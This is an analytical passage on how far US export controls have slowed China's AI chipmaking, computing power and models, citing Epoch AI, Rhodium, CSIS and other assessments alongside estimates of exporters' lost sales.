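Whether the controls are worth a trade conflict with China depends partly on what they have achieved since 2022. Researchers can measure, at least roughly, the AI chips China makes, the computing power it has installed, the quality of its AI models, and the sales exporters have lost. The controls seem to have held back Chinese chipmaking the most and Chinese models the least.

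### Chips made in China

In *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, considers what would have happened without the controls. He starts with the EUV machine that SMIC would have received in 2019. He argues that SMIC would have bought many more, that Beijing would have paid for the expansion, and that SMIC would now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. CXMT would also have found it easier to make high-bandwidth memory.

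Miller's best evidence is the market for older chips. China could freely buy the tools to make them, and its factories expanded so much that Western companies cut back their investment. But older chips are easier to make. Samsung and Intel have had EUV machines for years, yet TSMC still makes the processors for all four of the largest American designers, so SMIC might have struggled even with the best equipment.

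Miller called China a "marginal producer" partly because he relied on the official American figure of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025. Later estimates of Huawei's shipments were about four times as high. Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 18% as many as Nvidia sold in 2025 and will make 25% as many in 2026. But its 2026 output is still less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

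The gap in manufacturing technology is easier to link to the controls. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because SMIC has to keep working without EUV. Nvidia also plans to stack two layers of logic in 2028, two years before Huawei, which would widen the density gap to almost four times. These forecasts rely on both companies' published plans, and either company could miss its dates.

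### The domestic share of China's AI chip market

Chinese companies have meanwhile taken over much of their home market. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, though he was then lobbying for permission to sell there. The market research firm IDC put Chinese suppliers' share at about 30% in 2024 and 41% in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34% and Huawei 28%, leaving 38% for AMD and Chinese designers other than Huawei. If AMD had about 4%, as it did in 2025, Chinese companies supplied roughly 62%.

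A rising domestic share does not prove that China has replaced the foreign chips it lost. Suppose a country buys 95 foreign chips and 5 domestic ones, and a few years later buys 20 foreign and 30 domestic. The domestic share has risen from 5% to 60%, but the country is getting half as many chips in total. China's case is less extreme, because Huawei's shipments will roughly triple between 2024 and 2026. Market shares also leave out most smuggled chips and all the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

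So far, the controls have kept China from becoming a supplier of AI hardware to other countries. A Huawei executive said in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but that now looks premature. A year later Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Miller had found only one announced sale of Ascend chips outside China, a deal for 3,000 in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted.

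### Computing power installed in China

Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where they go. A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), gives the main results. The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and its share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 10% of the computing power but 18% of the chips. The average chip in China is therefore about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere:

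- China: 10 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.56
- everywhere else: 90 ÷ 82 ≈ 1.10

Taiwan's customs records do not show Huawei's own chips or the true destination of smuggled servers, so Epoch needs other evidence for much of China's stock of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

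Epoch also estimates that the 60 or so largest AI data centres, including some still under construction, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, or 27% of the world's AI computing power (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). That implies a world total of roughly 44 million H100-equivalents and about 4.4 million for China. Only three of the 60 sites are Chinese.

One of the largest Chinese sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images:

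1. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and worked out how much heat the units could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Other buildings had too little cooling for AI chips.
2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears in the images where fans were turning. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and they expected the last to open by December.
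3. They assumed that each building held the chips Huawei had been selling four months before it opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
4. They converted the chips to H100-equivalents, counting each 910C as 0.76, and got a total of about 81,000.

Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, is 3 to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. The images show the cooling equipment but not the chips, so the result depends heavily on Epoch's separate estimates of what Huawei sold and when.

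Huawei's Horinger data center is growing slowly by American standards. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. It now uses 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China's plentiful electricity makes this inefficiency easier to bear but does not increase the supply of chips.

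The United States has acquired about seven times as much computing power as China. Comparing their largest sites overstates this gap, because Colossus 2 has 14 times Horinger's capacity. The difference matters mostly for training the largest models.

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast predates the November rule on rentals. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use at home and abroad. It would have twelve times as much if Washington strictly limited rentals, stopped smuggling and withdrew permission to sell H200s. On these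 figures, about half of the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2027 would come from rentals, smuggled chips and H200 purchases.

Such ratios sound more decisive than they may be, because the world's AI computing power is growing very quickly. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the American stock grew at that rate, a ratio converts to a delay as follows:

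years behind = log(ratio) ÷ log(3.3)

- sevenfold gap: about 1.6 years
- twelvefold gap: about 2.1 years

Strict enforcement would double the gap, from sixfold to twelvefold, but set Chinese companies back by only another seven months or so.

Installed chips can also sit idle. Miller cited media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be unused, many of them in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. He suggested that the controls had worsened the problem by persuading these companies that buying AI chips was a political duty, but he called the evidence for this weak. Usable computing power now seems scarce, given the rising prices and Huawei's backlog in 2026.

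### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into an index, then works out how much earlier an American model reached the same score as each leading Chinese model. In *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023*, published in January 2026, it found that the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. In December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones. American companies also had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap may be longer.

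Some experts expected the gap to close sooner. Lennart Heim wrote in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. Two months later, Miller called the two sides "fairly evenly matched" on test scores. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that by January 2026 leading figures in China's AI industry were playing down the idea that it would soon overtake the United States.

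The lag in models is much shorter than the roughly 20-month lag in computing power. One reason is that training a single model takes only a small part of a country's supply, so a developer with good access can keep up even when the country as a whole is short of chips. Chinese developers can also read published research, train on the answers of American models and rent chips abroad. Test scores do not show which of these matters most.

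Chip shortages show more clearly in how many people a company can serve. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, it had to restrict access for paying developers, presumably because it had too few chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that money was no obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Heim similarly expected the United States' larger stock of chips to matter most for the wider use of AI.

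DeepSeek has since turned to Huawei. In December 2026 it said Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. This shows Huawei's chips can run a commercial service, but "substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it. DeepSeek also plans a gigawatt-scale cluster of Ascend 950DTs, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. A gigawatt would run about 560,000 of these chips at the power use Epoch expects in Horinger's next building, but Epoch expects Huawei to make only 320,000 in 2026. The finished cluster would have about a quarter of Colossus 2's present capacity.

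Training on Chinese chips is harder than running a finished model on them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expected developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. In a sign of progress, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If Chinese companies can do this routinely, controls on Nvidia's chips will matter less, and the supply of Huawei's chips will matter more.

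### What exporters have lost

The best-known study of the cost to American companies is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024). It examines companies whose Chinese customers the US government had put under export controls. In the weeks after an announcement, these suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

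Many of these companies also stopped selling to other Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. The study found no sign that they made up for the lost sales with new customers in the United States or allied countries. But it covers many industries, and mostly the years before the AI boom. A fall in share prices also reflects the losses investors feared, which may be larger or smaller than the actual losses.

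Nvidia's sales of the H20 fell by $4 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2025, when it sold none of the chips in China. Its revenue from data-centre computing fell by only 1%, to $33.8 billion, so sales of other chips must have risen by about $3.7 billion. Losing H20 sales would do Nvidia more harm if demand elsewhere fell.

Equipment makers are more exposed, because a Chinese chipmaker that learns to use a domestic etching machine may never go back to buying from Lam or Tokyo Electron. Foreign companies' share of the Chinese equipment market is already falling.

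The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives funding from technology companies, modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market in *Decoupling Risks* (2025). It estimated that American chip companies would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research spending by 24%. The present controls are much less severe than this scenario, and the estimate assumes that research spending falls when Chinese revenue does.

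Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and that Washington should combine narrower restrictions with steady investment in research. This argument would hold even if the controls had cost exporters little, as long as China eventually caught up.

### Why the controls' effect is hard to isolate

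Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, and comparing its output before and after 2022 is a poor substitute. The Chinese government had been spending heavily on the industry since 2014 and would have bought more domestic equipment anyway. The comparison would therefore attribute to the controls some progress that subsidies would have brought without them.

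Leaks such as Huawei's TSMC dies, its foreign memory and the smuggled Nvidia chips reduced the shortage that the controls were meant to create. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Strong Chinese models might mean that computing power matters less than Washington thought, or that Chinese developers had more of it than Washington intended, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s.

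American spending further complicates the comparison. The American share of new computing power would have risen in 2026 even if China had bought as many chips as before, because American companies were buying so many more. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world together have only about 18% of the computing power added since 2022, and most of them faced no comparable restrictions, so China's 10% does not by itself prove that the controls worked. China has some of the world's largest internet companies, and they have repeatedly tried to buy more chips than they could get, which is better evidence that the controls reduced China's share.

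### Two readings of the same facts

People who think the controls work cite Huawei's backlog, the high price of Nvidia chips in China and the 4% figure for Huawei's output, while those who think they backfire cite the domestic share of the chip market, the new Chinese equipment makers and DeepSeek's move to Ascend chips. These facts are compatible because the same shortage that harms China also encourages it to replace imports, by letting Chinese suppliers charge more and bringing them customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

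The warning has a precedent. In the early 2000s the United States tried to keep China "two generations behind" in high-performance processors, and this led China to try harder to build its own chip industry, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. Two decades later, however, China still cannot produce the most advanced processors.

What happens over the next few years should help to show which effect is larger:

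| What to watch | If the controls mainly slow China down | If they mainly speed up replacement |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips available to Chinese buyers | Supply stays below demand | Supply catches up with demand |
| Chinese lithography machines | Factories use them only when they cannot get ASML's | Factories choose them when both are available |
| Huawei's lag behind Nvidia | Stays at three to four years, or grows | Shrinks |
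| Huawei's AI chip exports | Negligible | Large enough to compete with Nvidia |

At the end of 2026, most of the evidence fits the middle column. The main exception is etching and deposition tools, because Chinese companies already supply about 40% of what China's chipmakers buy. The November rule should test this further. If it greatly reduces rented computing power and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027 and 2028, a lack of computing power was probably limiting them.

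If the controls were the main reason for China's self-sufficiency drive, allowing H200 sales should have weakened it, but Beijing restricted imports instead. This suggests that lifting the controls now would not restore the old market. China might still have behaved differently if the United States had never imposed them, because officials may have learned from the controls that American supply is unreliable.

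Rhodium's projections for 2030 help to put a size on the risk of backfiring. They give the ratio of American computing power to the amount available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals that let Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |

If strict enforcement caused Chinese output to grow quickly, the United States would have a fivefold lead, the same as if it had made deals and Chinese output had grown slowly. In every other comparison, strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead. But these ratios leave out lost sales, Chinese retaliation and the strain on allies, and a government might reasonably accept a smaller lead to avoid those.

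### Where the main assessments disagree

Assessments of the controls use different standards. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about advanced AI and the computing power it needs, so how the chip industry fares is secondary. Wessner, also writing for CSIS, is more concerned with whether American companies will still lead in chips years from now. Chatham House argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The evidence on AI models supports this claim, but defenders of the controls can accept it if they want only to delay China.

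The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against selling the H200 to China. It calculates that selling three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that whether to sell depends on how soon AI far surpasses human abilities.

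| Assessment | Judgement of the controls | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Miller, in AI Frontiers | A commanding lead in hardware, but little effect on models | Chipmaking, models and sales of AI infrastructure abroad |
| CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* | Analysts should judge them by their effect on AI | Who builds advanced AI first |
| Wessner, for CSIS | They delay China but cannot secure lasting leadership | American innovation |
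| Asia Society essay | Washington should tighten them | China's ability to make advanced chips |
| Council on Foreign Relations | They work, and H200 sales would undo much of the benefit | Computing power |
| Brookings | Loosening may be right if superintelligence is not close | How soon very capable AI arrives |
| Chatham House | They cannot stop China by themselves | China's AI development and bargaining with Beijing |
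| ITIF | Broader controls could do great harm to American companies | Revenue, research and jobs |

Some of the disagreement is factual, and better data could settle it. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be almost four times Nvidia's. Wessner and ITIF expect lost Chinese revenue to reduce American research, which can be checked against each company's accounts. Nvidia's accounts do not support this prediction so far, but the equipment makers' accounts still could.

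Better data would not settle how much a delay is worth, because that depends on how AI progresses. Brookings cites an article in which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman describe two possible futures. In one, AI is accelerating towards superintelligence that a rival would find hard to imitate, and the United States should tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability". In the other, progress levels off for a long time and China has time to catch up. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* also raises the question of whether AI that transforms the economy is two or three years away or more than a decade.

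Rhodium describes the same divide in Washington. Anthropic and many supporters of tighter controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which could give the leading country a decisive advantage. Jensen Huang and his allies expect more gradual progress, so they value a dependent Chinese customer more than a short lead. Rhodium judges that fully autonomous self-improvement is not yet possible but may be close. If self-improvement arrives in 2027 or 2028, an extra seven months' delay could matter a great deal. If it is ten years away, China's ability to make its own lithography machines and memory will matter much more than who can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia today.
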